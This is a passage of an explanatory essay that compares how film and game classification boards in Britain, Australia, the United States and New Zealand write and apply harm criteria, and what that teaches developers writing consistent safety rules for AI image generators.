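# What film and game classification boards teach about writing consistent harm rules for image generators

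## How classification boards work, and what consistency means

A classification board assigns age ratings to films, games or publications under published criteria, or refuses them a rating. Parents use the ratings to choose what children watch, and cinemas and shops use them to decide whom they may admit or sell to. Some boards can also keep a work off the market.

The film industry founded the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) in 1912 because local authorities had begun imposing their own, widely varying censorship standards, according to the BBFC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. According to the annual reports of the Classification Board and Classification Review Board (2025), Australia followed in 1917 with a Commonwealth Film Censorship Board, and a 1995 Act changed its main job from censoring to classifying.

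Developers of image generators, AI systems that make pictures from written requests, face a newer version of the same problem. They write a safety specification, the rules for what the system may and may not produce, and many people and programs then have to apply it consistently. How much developers can borrow from the boards depends on how consistent the boards are and which of their practices make them consistent.

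### One film, from submission to appeal

*Gladiator II*, Ridley Scott's 2024 film about arena fighting in ancient Rome, received two Australian classification decisions within eleven days. A distributor starts the process by applying and paying a fee. The Classification Board then has 20 days by law, or five for a priority application, though it aims to classify cinema films in three. Members watch the film and take handwritten notes on blue paper, which they call "Blues", then use them to discuss the moments with the most impact.

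Australia's Classification Board judges six elements separately: themes, violence, sex, language, drug use and nudity. It grades each element's impact, meaning how strongly the content affects a viewer. Very mild impact corresponds to a G rating, mild to PG, moderate to M, strong to MA 15+ and high to R 18+. The element with the highest impact sets the rating. Context, such as story, tone and realism, can raise or lower a grade. The Board publishes the rating in a public database with content advice, a short statement of which elements led to the rating.

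On 21 November 2024 the Board gave *Gladiator II* an MA 15+, which bars children under 15 unless a responsible adult comes with them. The advice read "Strong themes and violence". Paramount, the distributor, asked for a review. According to the Classification Review Board's *Gladiator II classified MA 15+* (2024), the Review Board is an independent body whose fresh decision replaces the first. Three of its members met on 2 December, watched the film, considered Paramount's submission and unanimously gave it the same rating.

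The Classification Review Board gave its reasons in *Decision and reasons for decision* (2024). The panel graded the violence strong, the themes moderate, the sex, language and drug use mild, and the nudity very mild. It listed what made the violence strong, including severed heads, a forearm stump and repeated sprays of blood, and added that the impact built up across the film. The new advice was "Strong violence and injury detail".

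The second panel's advice left out the word "themes". Since the Board names in its advice whatever drove the rating, the first panel had presumably graded the themes strong, while the second found them moderate. So two panels applying the same Act and guidelines to the same film agreed on the rating but, it seems, disagreed on one of the six judgements behind it. Australian Classification's *Gladiator II* page also has an entry for a home version, for which the applicant was the ratings company Spherex. Its advice has a third wording, "Strong bloody violence and injury detail", and it lists the sex as "None", where the Review Board had found mild sexual references. If the two versions have the same content, that is another disagreement that the shared MA 15+ rating doesn't show.

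Few films get this kind of review. The Classification Review Board's *Review decisions* page lists 17 decisions from 2021 to 2025, while the Classification Board made 829 decisions in the financial year 2024–25 alone.

### Where boards get their authority

Australia's Parliament created its classification boards by statute, and federal, state and territory ministers agree the code and guidelines that the boards apply. New Zealand's Classification Office is also statutory, an independent Crown entity working under a 1993 Act, but many films never reach it because distributors go first to a separate labelling body. According to the Office's *The classification process*, that body assigns a G, PG or M itself if Australia or Britain left the film unrestricted, or if it sees nothing that warrants a restriction. It sends the Office the films that either country restricted and any others that might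 need a restriction. An adviser at the Office assesses the film and recommends a classification, senior staff review it, and the decision goes on a public register. People who disagree with a recent decision can ask the Film and Literature Board of Review for a new one, according to the Office's *Our role*.

In Britain, the legal force of a BBFC rating depends on how a film is released. Local authorities have the final say over what cinemas show, and the Independent Cinema Office's *Useful exhibitor resources* notes that a film may show without a BBFC rating if the local authority permits it. Under the Video Recordings Act 1984, it is illegal to supply most discs without a BBFC classification. No such law applies to streaming, where platforms use the ratings by agreement.

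According to the BBFC's *Student FAQs*, two compliance officers watch a cinema film together, tag issues such as swearing or nudity on an online platform, and weigh context and tone. They then write a report recommending a rating, which goes to an approval team. Hard cases go to senior staff. Under the BBFC's *Terms and conditions*, when the BBFC offers a category for a video, the distributor has 42 days to appeal. An independent committee hears appeals about discs, but distributors of online-only works can only ask the BBFC to reconsider.

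In the United States the film industry rates itself. The Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the big studios, runs the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA), and no federal law requires a film to carry its rating. Appeals go to a panel of people from film distribution and exhibition. When that panel upheld an R rating for Kevin Smith's *The 4:30 Movie*, CARA (2024) described the case in four sentences and gave "sexual content" as the only reason. A drafter could not learn from this how much sexual content makes an R. The Australian reasons for *Gladiator II* are also short, but they include six grades and a list of shots, which makes them far more useful to anyone who wants to copy a method.

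### How an image generator applies its specification

Designs vary, but a developer can enforce a safety specification at three points. During training, engineers remove forbidden kinds of images from the data and adjust the model so that it tends not to produce them. When a user submits a prompt, a program, often a language model, reads it and passes, rewrites or refuses it. After the image is generated, another program checks it before the user sees it. This program may be a classifier trained on labelled examples or an AI judge, a model that reads a written rule and decides whether the image breaks it.

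The prompt check and the image check work from different evidence. An innocuous prompt such as "a field hospital after the battle" can produce a gory image, and a violent prompt can produce a cartoon. Neither check has the two hours of story that a board member sees, so the Review Board's point about violence building up across a film doesn't apply to a single image.

Writing rules for classification boards and for image generators poses much the same problem. Others have to apply a term such as "graphic violence" to cases that nobody foresaw, and they cannot ask the author what it meant. Boards also increasingly write rules for machines to apply. In 2024–25 the International Age Rating Coalition's software produced 394,619 Australian game ratings, and the Board and its delegates checked a small share of them. The glossary in the Classification Board and Classification Review Board reports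 defines a classification tool as something that lets "a person or artificial intelligence" classify content.

Two differences limit the comparison between classification boards and image generators. A distributor cooperates with a board because it wants a rating, whereas some users of an image generator try to get around its rules. A board can also choose from several categories, while a generator usually has to allow or refuse a request, so its decision on a borderline case has larger consequences.

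### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. "No visible genitals" is a rule because its author has decided in advance what counts, and whoever applies it only has to look. With a standard such as "not gratuitous", the person applying it has to decide what the word means in each case.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the economic costs of the two approaches. Rules usually take more work to create, because the author has to think the cases through beforehand. Standards usually take more work to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the official who judges them later. When people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are also more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided only after they have acted.

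A rule is worth writing instead of a standard once the time it saves across all cases exceeds the extra time it takes to draft. If a rule takes 100 hours longer to write and saves a human rater six minutes per case, it breaks even at 1,000 cases. That is more than the Australian Board decided in all of 2024–25, but a trivial number for a popular image generator. An AI judge can process either one in moments, so a rule saves it little time. The main problem with giving it a standard is disagreement, because two judges, or one judge on two occasions, interpret "gratuitous" differently.

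Rules can be overinclusive or underinclusive, as Kaplow discusses. Applied literally, "no visible genitals" blocks Michelangelo's *David* and an anatomy diagram but allows a sexualized picture that stops just short of showing them. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether its content is set before or after the act, and *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) makes the same distinction. A rule with written exceptions for sculpture and medical illustration is therefore still a rule. Drafters can often fix an imprecise rule by adding detail in advance, without resorting to a standard such as "gratuitous".

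Boards use both rules and standards. Since September 2024, Australia has automatically rated any game with simulated gambling R 18+, which is a pure rule. Most film criteria are standards, which boards make more definite through precedent, using earlier decisions to guide later ones. The Australian Classification Board's *Modernising Australia's Classification Scheme* (2024) describes "Benchmarks" and "Board Standards" that the Board revises every year based on its own decisions.

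Sometimes a board has something close to a rule, but a broader standard can override it. In 2010 the BBFC gave *The King's Speech*, a drama about George VI's stammer, a 15 for strong language. Its guideline for the lower 12A category allowed such language only if infrequent, and the king swears several times in each of two speech-therapy scenes. The distributor, Momentum, appealed, as Wiseman (2010) reported that October, and the BBFC lowered the rating to 12A. It relied on a clause against applying the criteria in "an over literal way" where the result would "confound audience expectations". The outcome was probably sensible, but it meant that distributors could no longer predict a rating just from how often a film used strong language.

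### Four kinds of consistency

Consistency means deciding like cases alike, and there are at least four ways to fail at it.

Raters can disagree about the same material. In December 2025, X Corp, the company behind the social network X, had an Australian panel review a video that the Board had refused to classify. The majority gave it an R 18+ and a minority would have refused it, according to the Classification Review Board's *Decision and reasons for decision* (2025). The following May, the majority refused to classify another video and the minority preferred R 18+, according to the Classification Review Board's *Decision and reasons for decision* (2026). Both panels split over whether adults may see the material at all, which is about the largest disagreement the system allows.

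Decisions can also change over time. *Raging Bull* was rated X in Britain in 1980 and 18 in 2000, and is now a 15. The BBFC openly attributes such changes to its practice of assessing resubmitted films under its current guidelines. Ratings drift, in which the contents of a category gradually change while its name stays the same, is more troublesome. A similar change happens abruptly in image generators when a developer replaces the model behind a check but leaves the written rule as it was.

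Consistency between elements is harder to define. "Strong" violence and "strong" sex both lead to an MA 15+ rating, but there is no common unit for comparing a severed head with a sex scene. In 2024 the Australian Classification Board asked for a review to align impact levels and "differing restrictions across classifiable elements", which suggests that it did not think they were fully aligned.

The last kind of consistency is between boards. In 2010 *Blue Valentine*, a drama about a failing marriage, got a 15 in Britain and an NC-17 in the United States, as Screen Daily noted. An NC-17 bars everyone aged 17 or under, though an appeal later reduced the American rating to an R. Boards serve different publics, so not every gap between them is a fault. A gap is harder to excuse when a single company's request check and image check use different definitions of "graphic".

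### Measuring agreement between raters

The obvious measure is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree, but this flatters them, because they would agree on many cases by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for that. Suppose two raters label the same 100 images:

| | Rater B: unsafe | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: unsafe** | 15 | 10 | 25 |
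| **Rater A: safe** | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 70 images, or 85%. If each had assigned labels at random while keeping their own totals, both would say "unsafe" 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of the time and "safe" 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of the time, so chance would produce 65% agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

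The raters agreed on 85% of the images overall, but on only half of the 30 that at least one of them flagged. Kappa depends on how common unsafe images are. If both raters had said "unsafe" for only 2 images and "safe" for 83, with the same 10 and 5 in dispute, agreement would still be 85% but kappa would fall to about 0.13. Most requests to a general-purpose image generator are presumably harmless, so a high percentage of agreement between its safety checks is weak evidence that they agree about harm. For scales with several steps, such as G to R 18+, statisticians use a weighted kappa, which treats a one-step difference as less serious than a four-step one.

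None of this shows that the raters are right. Two people who label every image safe agree perfectly, but their labels are useless, and two AI judges trained on the same mistaken examples will make the same mistakes. If each image has one correct label, however, one rater must be wrong on each of the 15 disputed images, so their average error rate is at least 7.5%. The meaning of "correct" is also unsettled for a word like "graphic", since a label could follow the written criteria and still be one that most parents would reject.

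## How written guidelines turn a harm category into a test

Written criteria have to be definite before anyone can say that a rater got a case wrong. Boards start with a broad worry, such as violence that might frighten or harm children, and break it into questions that a rater can answer about a particular film. The British, Australian, American and New Zealand criteria use much the same devices: graded elements, context factors, countable rules and absolute prohibitions. They differ widely in how much they rely on each device, and all of them leave some judgment to the rater.

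### Elements and grades

Australian raters work from three documents. The 1995 Act lists what they must consider, including the standards of "reasonable adults", the work's artistic or educational merit and its likely audience. The National Classification Code adds four principles. Adults should be free to see what they want, minors need protection from material likely to harm or disturb them, and nobody should have to face offensive material they didn't ask for. The fourth principle requires raters to consider community concerns about demeaning portrayals and about depictions that condone or incite violence. These principles can conflict, and the Code doesn't rank them.

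The thresholds themselves are in the Australian Government's *Guidelines for the Classification of Films 2012* (2012). These were still in force in 2026, when the government consulted on changing them, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Modernising and Harmonising Classification Standards*. Each category from G to R 18+ has a ceiling on impact, followed by a limit for each of the six elements. Two of the elements show how the parts fit together:

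| Category | Highest impact | Violence | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **G** | Very mild | Low sense of threat or menace, justified by context; no sexual violence | Justified by context |
| **PG** | Mild | Mild and infrequent, justified by context; no sexual violence | Justified by context |
| **M** | Moderate | Moderate, if justified by context; sexual violence very limited | Justified by context |
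| **MA 15+** | Strong | Justified by context; sexual violence only implied | Justified by context |
| **R 18+** | High | Permitted; sexual violence only implied | Permitted |

The nudity limit is worded identically in the four categories from G to MA 15+, so a rater choosing between them for a nude scene has to decide on impact alone. The violence limits help more in the lower categories, where they cover menace and frequency. At M, though, the limit of "moderate" violence only repeats the category's "moderate" ceiling.

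Raters grade impact by looking at how the film presents its material. Impact may be higher if a scene is more detailed, for example through close-ups or slow motion, or if lighting, perspective, sound or special effects accentuate it. It may also be higher if the scene is long, recurs often, or looks realistic rather than stylised. Impact may be lower if a character only mentions something or the film shows it incidentally. Raters also consider purpose, tone and the cumulative effect of all the elements.

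This is probably the most useful list in the Australian criteria, because two people can check most of the features by looking. But it shows only whether a feature raises or lowers the grade. A rater still has to decide how much a close-up raises it, and whether one brief close-up outweighs a long scene in wide shot.

Much of the list also works for a single picture. An AI judge can assess detail, framing, lighting and realism, but slow motion, sound and repetition across scenes don't apply. Duration is less clear, since a viewer can look at a still image for as long as they like.

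The BBFC describes its grades in more detail. Its current Classification Guidelines, published in March 2024, are stricter on violence, as it announced in *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* (2024). At U, the lowest rating, violence should be very mild, though mild violence may pass if it is comic, animated or wholly unrealistic. At PG, violence is usually mild, but moderate violence without detail may pass in a historical, comic or fantasy setting. A 12A film can have moderate violence as long as it doesn't dwell on detail or emphasise injuries and blood, and context can justify an occasional gory moment. At 15, violence may be strong, but the film shouldn't dwell on the infliction of pain or injury, and the strongest gory images are unlikely to pass. At 18, the BBFC mostly lets adults choose for themselves.

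The limits for the other elements follow a similar pattern. Under the BBFC's guide to language, a U film can contain very mild bad language, though frequent use may lead to a higher rating. The usual ceiling rises to mild at PG, moderate at 12A and strong at 15. Nudity without sexual context can appear even at U, while sexual nudity must be brief and discreet at 12A. Films rated 12A should not glamorise drug misuse. A 15 can show people taking drugs, as long as the work as a whole doesn't encourage it.

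These limits use the same kind of adjectives as the Australian ones, but they also give a British rater something to look for in the shot itself, such as whether it "dwells" on an injury, though people can disagree about that.

Under the Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), American raters choose the rating that they believe would best reflect the opinion of most American parents. New raters must have children between 5 and 15, and the chairperson of CARA, the Association's rating body, maintains a training curriculum on the standards that most parents apply. The raters are a small group predicting what other parents would think, but a researcher could in principle check their prediction by showing the film to a sample of parents and asking them. To check whether violence is "strong", the researcher would first have to decide whose reaction counts.

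### What counts as context

All four countries let context change a decision, but they don't count the same things as context.

The BBFC has the fullest list of factors. Its raters consider context, which covers a work's setting, presentation, apparent intention, date, likely audience expectations and any special merits. They treat theme separately. How a work handles a subject usually matters more than the subject itself, although themes such as sexual violence are unlikely to suit U or PG. Raters also consider tone and impact, meaning how the work makes viewers feel, so a bleak film can get a higher rating even if no single scene breaks a limit.

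The Australian limits for ratings from G to R 18+ contain the phrase "justified by context" 25 times. The Australian Government defines neither "justified" nor "context" in its list of terms, and explains only that the story-line or themes may justify an element. That could mean that the story needs the material, or that it makes the material easier to watch. The two readings can conflict, since an amputation may be essential to the plot of a war film and still be very hard to watch.

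The countries differ most on whether raters may consider a film's merit. British, Australian and New Zealand raters may, but CARA doesn't evaluate a film's "quality or social value", according to the Motion Picture Association. A serious war film and a poor imitation with identical shots should therefore get the same American rating, unless parents would react to them differently.

Some of these context factors would work better than others in a developer's safety specification. Setting and realism are visible in a picture, but a checker would mostly have to infer intention and merit from the user's request. That inference is unreliable because anyone can add "for a medical textbook" to a request.

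### Rules that count

The most precise rule in these criteria covers swearing. Under the Motion Picture Association's rules, a film that uses one of the "harsher sexually-derived words" once, as an expletive, gets at least a PG-13. A second use, or a single use in a sexual context, requires an R. The raters can still give the film a PG-13 if two-thirds of them vote that most American parents would find that appropriate because of the context or manner of use, or because the words are inconspicuous.

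Raters should rarely disagree about whether a word was used twice, although they might if it was mumbled or half-finished. The exception does not make the rule meaningless, because raters can apply it only on stated grounds and with a supermajority. The BBFC had no such exception when it lowered the rating of *The King's Speech* in 2010, and relied instead on a general clause against over-literal readings.

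The American exception also seems narrow in practice. The Motion Picture Association's *Common Descriptor Elements*, a guide for parents, describes a PG-13 film as one that may have a single F-word and, "although not the norm, possibly one or two more".

The BBFC has since moved further from counting. Under its current criterion for strong language at 12A, frequency is only one factor, alongside who is speaking, how, and with what justification. *The King's Speech* would fit this criterion more easily, but distributors of other films would find it harder to predict their rating.

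Several other American rules work as triggers. Any drug use initially requires at least a PG-13, as does more than brief nudity. A mature theme alone can't take a film above PG-13, though a depiction of something related to that theme can. Violence has no such trigger, and at PG-13 it should generally not be "both realistic and extreme or persistent". A film with two casual expletives therefore gets an automatic R, subject to the special vote, while raters have to discuss the rating of a film with several realistic killings. Expletives are easier to count, and a drafter who wants raters to agree will be tempted to write rules about whatever is easy to count, though parents probably don't worry more about expletives than about killings.

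A rule for still images can name visible details for a checker to look for. The Association's guide shows how to do this for nudity without blocking every statue. It generally treats a full-frontal view of the pubic region as "graphic" nudity, which belongs at R or NC-17. But it allows some artwork at PG-13 if the nudity isn't sexual and the work resembles the classical art commonly displayed in museums. This would allow Michelangelo's *David*. A rater still has to decide whether a work resembles museum art, but only if the image shows full-frontal nudity.

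### Absolute prohibitions

New Zealand law requires raters to ban some material outright and to weigh the rest. Section 3 of the *Films, Videos, and Publications Classification Act 1993* defines a publication as "objectionable", the legal term for banned material, if its availability is likely to be "injurious to the public good". A publication is automatically objectionable, without raters having to weigh the public good, if it promotes or supports, or tends to promote or support, any of six listed things. These include the sexual exploitation of children, the use of violence to compel sex, bestiality, and acts of torture or extreme cruelty.

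If nothing on that list applies, raters give "particular weight" to how far, and in what way, the publication deals with a longer list of matters. These include serious physical harm, sexual violence, degrading conduct, the encouragement of crime or terrorism, and any suggestion that a group of people is inherently inferior. Raters must also consider the dominant effect of the whole work, the impact of the medium, any merit, the likely audience, the intended purpose and any other relevant circumstances of its use.

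The order of these steps makes the prohibitions absolute. Parliament expressly confined the weighing factors to publications outside the list of six, so a film that promotes torture is prohibited regardless of its artistic merit.

Torture is on both lists, however. Under Parliament's rule, a film that supports torture is objectionable whatever its context, but raters weigh a film that only depicts it. They therefore need context to judge the work's attitude to torture and decide which rule applies, since the same footage might appear in a documentary or a recruitment video. A single picture with no story or caption often gives them little evidence of that attitude.

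Under the Australian Government's guidelines, raters must refuse classification to a film that depicts child sexual abuse, whether or not the film approves of it. To refuse a film for violence, they must find the depiction "gratuitous, exploitative or offensive". They must also find that its impact is very high or that it is excessively frequent, prolonged or detailed, with a separate test for cruelty and real violence. The guidelines define "offensive" as causing "outrage or extreme disgust" and leave the definition of "gratuitous" to the Macquarie Dictionary.

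In the Australian wording, the ground that covers child abuse applies to anyone who "is, or appears to be" under 18. Including apparent age matters particularly for image generators, because an invented person has no date of birth and a rule about actual age wouldn't cover them. A rule about apparent age can work, though checkers will disagree about young-looking adults.

The BBFC usually deals with difficult material by giving it a higher rating. It requires cuts or refuses classification when even an 18 isn't enough, most often because the material breaks the criminal law or risks harm, for example by making sexual violence look appealing. The BBFC has little discretion once a breach of the law is clear, but deciding what looks appealing, and to whom, takes at least as much judgment as setting any age rating.

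### A battlefield injury under three sets of criteria

Suppose a film about the First World War contains this scene. A shell lands in a trench, and a soldier slumps against the wall with his leg gone below the knee. The camera holds a close-up of the stump for five seconds while blood pumps onto the mud. He screams, a medic ties a tourniquet, and stretcher-bearers carry him away. Nothing else in the film is as bloody.

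A British rater would choose between 12A and 15. The scene could count as an occasional gory moment justified by context, because it is the only gory scene and the historical setting is serious. But a five-second close-up looks like emphasis on injury and blood, which a 12A should avoid. The choice depends largely on whether five seconds is still a "moment". A 15 would raise few problems, because the camera dwells on the wound rather than on anyone inflicting it, and films have shown much worse.

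In Australia's guidelines, "violence" includes the effects of violence, so a shell wound counts even if the audience never sees who fired the shell. Close-ups and realism both raise the impact, and perhaps the length of time the wound is on screen does too. The rater then has to decide whether the impact is moderate, for an M, or strong, for an MA 15+, but the guidelines have no method for converting these features into a rating.

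Precedent helps a little. The Review Board counted a forearm stump towards the strong violence in *Gladiator II*, but that film also had a lot of other gore. An MA 15+ rating seems more likely for the soldier's scene, but a rater could defend an M.

An American rater would first ask whether the violence is both realistic and either extreme or persistent. It is realistic, and one scene isn't persistent, so the answer depends on whether it is extreme. The Motion Picture Association's descriptor guide describes PG-13 violence as having "little to no lingering details" and says an R film may include dismemberment. It also marks "gore", a term that covers dismemberment and open wounds, as R. These definitions support an R more firmly than the British criteria support a 15. The rater could still conclude that most parents would accept the shot in a film about the war.

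If the director moves the camera back so that the soldier is a small figure at the edge of the frame, the scene probably now fits a 12A in Britain, an M in Australia and a PG-13 in the United States, even though the injury is the same. A British rater would no longer see any emphasis on the blood, an Australian could call the depiction incidental, and an American would find no lingering detail.

For classification boards, how graphic a scene is depends heavily on framing and detail. A safety specification that only listed forbidden injuries would not account for this. A program that checks the user's request would also have trouble, since "a soldier who has lost a leg" could produce a graphic image or a mild one.

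### Content advice as a statement of reasons

Content advice gives the public at least part of the reason for a rating. The BBFC's entry for *The Hunger Games: Sunrise on the Reaping* (2026), a film in which young people must fight for their lives, summarises the content as "moderate violence, injury detail, threat, upsetting scenes". "Moderate" presumably applies to more than the violence, but the wording doesn't make that clear.

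Notes on eight kinds of content follow the summary. The note on violence describes fights with knives, spears and axes, and attacks by fantastical creatures. The one on injury detail mentions "bloody burns, cuts and bruises" in the aftermath. Some notes also give frequency, such as occasional mild bad language and "frequently intense" scenes in which children face attack or threats. The BBFC adds that this threat "takes place within a clear sci-fi setting", a context factor that presumably counted in the film's favour.

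These notes are far more informative than the four-word summaries on many posters, and a drafter could use them as examples. But they don't explain how the facts lead to the grade. Axes, bloody burns and the deaths of children count as "moderate" violence, and a reader can't tell which additional shot would have made it "strong".

The BBFC classified five cinema versions of the film between 14 October and 12 November 2026 and gave them all identical advice. This is the minimum consistency to expect for one film in different formats, although the Australian advice for *Gladiator II* used different wording for the cinema and home versions.

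The Australian Classification Board publishes a grade for each element of a film but doesn't describe the scenes behind it. It rated *The Sapphires* (2012) PG, with mild themes, violence, language and sex, very mild drug use, and no nudity. Someone teaching an AI judge what "mild violence" means would need both the British description and the Australian grade, preferably for the same film.

In *Classification Board updates consumer advice to help Australians stay informed*, the Australian Board announced that it would tell viewers about content such as bullying, suicide and self-harm. Previously, the advice could cover these under the broad element of "themes" without naming them. More specific labels help viewers with particular concerns, though viewers still can't tell from the word "suicide" whether a film shows it or only mentions it.

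Film raters in the United States write better reasons for their ratings than the public sees. Each rater submits a preliminary ballot after the screening, and the panel then discusses the film and agrees on a rating. On a final ballot, each rater records the details they think require that rating. The Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) keeps these ballots confidential and uses them to write a short descriptor, which covers only content strong enough to merit the rating. An R-rated film described only as having "sexual content" may also contain violence at a PG-13 level. A developer who used these descriptors as training labels, and assumed a film had no violence if its descriptor didn't mention any, would therefore mislabel many films.

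### Whether "strong" and "moderate" settle anything

Replacing "graphic violence" with "strong violence" may not achieve anything. The Australian Government's film guidelines define 13 terms at the end, but not "impact", "mild", "moderate" or "strong". Their definition of violence uses the word itself, beginning with "acts of violence". Raters can't learn from the text where "moderate" ends.

The Department of Infrastructure's *Update to modernise and harmonise classification guidelines 2025* (2025) reports a review of Australia's classification guidelines for the government. After public workshops and contact with more than 35 expert stakeholder groups, the consultants called the guidelines' language ambiguous and open to "broad interpretation and potential bias". They wanted clear definitions and thresholds, based partly on evidence of harm.

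As an example of possible bias, they reported that raters often automatically treat sex scenes as having higher impact if the scenes involve anyone other than a man and a woman. Testing that claim would require comparing ratings of otherwise similar scenes. But the example shows how a rater could attribute almost any discomfort to "impact" without breaking a written rule.

The Classification Board sees less need for change. In the *Classification Board's submission to Modernising and Harmonising Classification Standards* (2026), it called the existing standards trusted and "broadly fit for purpose", needing only minor amendments. In its full submission, it noted that it had classified more than 80% of the 20 highest-earning films at the Australian box office in 2025. This suggests that distributors still want its decisions for important releases, but it is weak evidence that the adjectives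 are clear, since distributors might value the Board's authority even if its grades are unpredictable.

A better defence is that raters learn what these words mean from past cases, not from the guidelines. In 2024 the Australian Classification Board said its members watch up to five hours of material a day and write a report justifying every decision, and that the resulting benchmarks also set the standard for outside classifiers and rating software. On this account, "strong" means "like the cases that we have called strong". That can be a good way to fix a meaning. Few people could define "burgundy", but with a colour chart they would mostly agree on what matches it.

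The Board's own requests in 2024 suggest that examples alone hadn't been enough. It asked for definitions of coarse language, drugs and nudity, and for a description of the violence each category allows. It also wanted to publish an indicative list of swear words for each level. These requests overlap a good deal with what the consultants proposed a year later, though the Board may regard them as minor.

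The Board also had trouble with films on the border between mild and moderate. It gave *Maleficent*, a dark fairy tale, an M because its impact went beyond PG, but judged the musical comedy *Mean Girls* a high PG. Such decisions often divide the public and lead to complaints. The Board proposed a new category between PG and M for "mild+" content. This would give parents more precise information, but raters would have two borders to argue about instead of one.

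The best evidence that drafters can define severity words is the US Motion Picture Association's new guide, which defines many of its terms by things a viewer can see or count. "Bloody" violence has an elevated amount of blood that splatters, spurts, drips or pools, and "brief" language usually means one to three instances. Deseret News (2025) reported on the guide in November 2025 and quoted Scott Young, who had spent more than 30 years on the rating board, as calling it "the most information that they've ever given out".

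The guide distinguishes "strong bloody" violence, much of which is both strong and bloody, from "strong/bloody" violence, where some scenes are strong and others are bloody. A rater or an AI judge can use this distinction, though probably few parents notice the slash.

But the guide defines "strong" much less successfully, as violence that feels "particularly strong or brutal or harsh". The word's meaning also changes with the rating. At PG-13 it means violence near the top of the PG-13 range, and at R it means violence near the top of the R range. In Australia, violence with a strong impact gets an MA 15+, and in Britain strong violence normally gets a 15. A developer who mixed American, Australian and British examples would teach an AI judge three different meanings of "strong".

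The critics are right that the Australian text leaves its main terms undefined. Trained raters may still share an understanding of those terms, but public trust doesn't show whether they do. Neither does the review's finding that most adults and children consider words like "mild" and "strong" helpful, because people can find a label helpful while understanding it differently. Having trained raters grade the same scenes independently would test this. The classification of *Gladiator II* came close to such a test, and the two panels agreed on the rating but apparently not on whether the themes were strong.

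An AI judge given only the written guidelines is in a worse position than either panel, because it has the adjectives but not the Board's benchmarks. Its developer could set out the rule for each rating and add case studies, as the BBFC does in its guide to language.

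## What appeals and court rulings reveal about the criteria

When a distributor or a campaign group disputes a rating, an appeal panel or a court has to decide what the written criteria mean. These rulings help people drafting harm rules because lawyers on both sides have searched the wording for ambiguities. They reveal much less about how consistently a board rates ordinary films, since very few ratings reach a panel or court.

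### How appeals work

Appeal panels in Australia, Britain and New Zealand rate the work again instead of asking whether the first decision was reasonable. Courts can correct legal mistakes, but they leave the rating to the panel.

| | Australia | Britain (discs) | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel** | Classification Review Board | Video Appeals Committee | Film and Literature Board of Review |
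| **Who can appeal** | The applicant and the publisher, among others | Only whoever submitted the work | People who disagree with the decision, including outside groups |
| **What the panel does** | Classifies the work again | Hears the case again | Re-examines the work and disregards the first decision |
| **What courts examine** | Whether the decision was lawful | Whether the panel made a legal error or was wholly unreasonable | Questions of law only |

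The panels also have different kinds of members. Australian ministers are supposed to appoint people who broadly represent the community. The British committee that heard an important 1999 appeal about pornography included two novelists, a lawyer and a child psychiatrist, with a former senior prosecutor as chair. The American panel's members come from the film trade.

An Australian classification review can resemble a small trial. When the Classification Review Board (2005) considered *9 Songs*, a British film with unsimulated sex, the distributor brought a solicitor and two expert witnesses, and the Australian Family Association and the Communications Law Centre took part as interested parties. The Board (2006) deliberated in private on *Viva Erotica*, another sexually explicit film, then asked the distributor for more information, sent it to the interested parties and met again by teleconference.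 In December 2006, the Board (2006) declined to hear an application about a pornographic film because it was late.

Panels don't have to be unanimous. The majority prevailed in both split Australian decisions about X Corp's videos. The British committee has decided by four votes to three, so one person's vote can determine whether adults may buy a game.

### A film rule too vague to apply

In 1965 Dallas created a board of nine unpaid members to decide which films were "not suitable" for people under 16. Cinemas needed a special licence to show those films, and the city could fine them for admitting an unaccompanied child. The board could classify a film as not suitable if it portrayed "sexual promiscuity" in a way likely to encourage delinquency or promiscuity among the young. "Likely" meant a substantial probability that the film would give them the impression that such conduct was "profitable,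 desirable, acceptable, respectable, praiseworthy or commonly accepted".

Each of the city's definitions used another word that needed defining, even though the rules seem carefully drafted. The city defined its terms, told the board to consider each film as a whole, and required it to weigh harm against artistic and educational value.

The board applied the rule to *Viva Maria*, a French comedy. Five members watched the film, eight voted it "not suitable", and the board gave no reasons. Two members, a clergyman and a lawyer, later testified that several scenes went against "acceptable and approved behavior", which wasn't the test. They conceded that sacrilege, which the rule didn't mention, might have influenced the board, and that viewers had to infer the film's promiscuity. The trial judge watched the film, found "two or three features" unsuitable without saying which, and ruled for the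 city.

In *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Dallas's film classification rule was unconstitutionally vague. The rule's term "sexual promiscuity" could cover any sexual contact outside marriage, depending on the viewer's morals. Having a judge review the film afresh didn't solve the problem, because the judge had to apply the same vague words. The Court also didn't excuse the vagueness on the grounds that Dallas was classifying films, not banning them, or that it was trying to protect children. The justices worried that filmmakers who couldn't tell what the rule meant would make only innocuous films.

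The Court ruled 8–1 against Dallas's ordinance and on the same day upheld a general law against giving harmful material to minors, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia notes in *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. Dallas*. So the justices objected to the ordinance's wording but accepted separate rules for children.

A safety specification can be too vague in the same way a law can, although the First Amendment limits governments and doesn't require private developers to write clear rules. If a developer defines "graphic" as "disturbing", and "disturbing" as "likely to upset a typical viewer", a second AI judge reviewing the first one's decisions would only add another opinion about who is typical. The drafter has to keep defining terms until they name something a checker can look for in the picture.

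Dallas was right to require its board to consider the whole film. Israel's film board ordered a distributor to cut pornographic parts of a film. In *Station Film Co. v. The Film Review Board*, the Supreme Court of Israel cancelled most of the cuts because the board had not considered what those parts contributed to the work. A program that blocks a prompt because it contains the word "blood", or judges a picture only by a patch of bare skin, makes much the same mistake.

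### "Harm" in British video law

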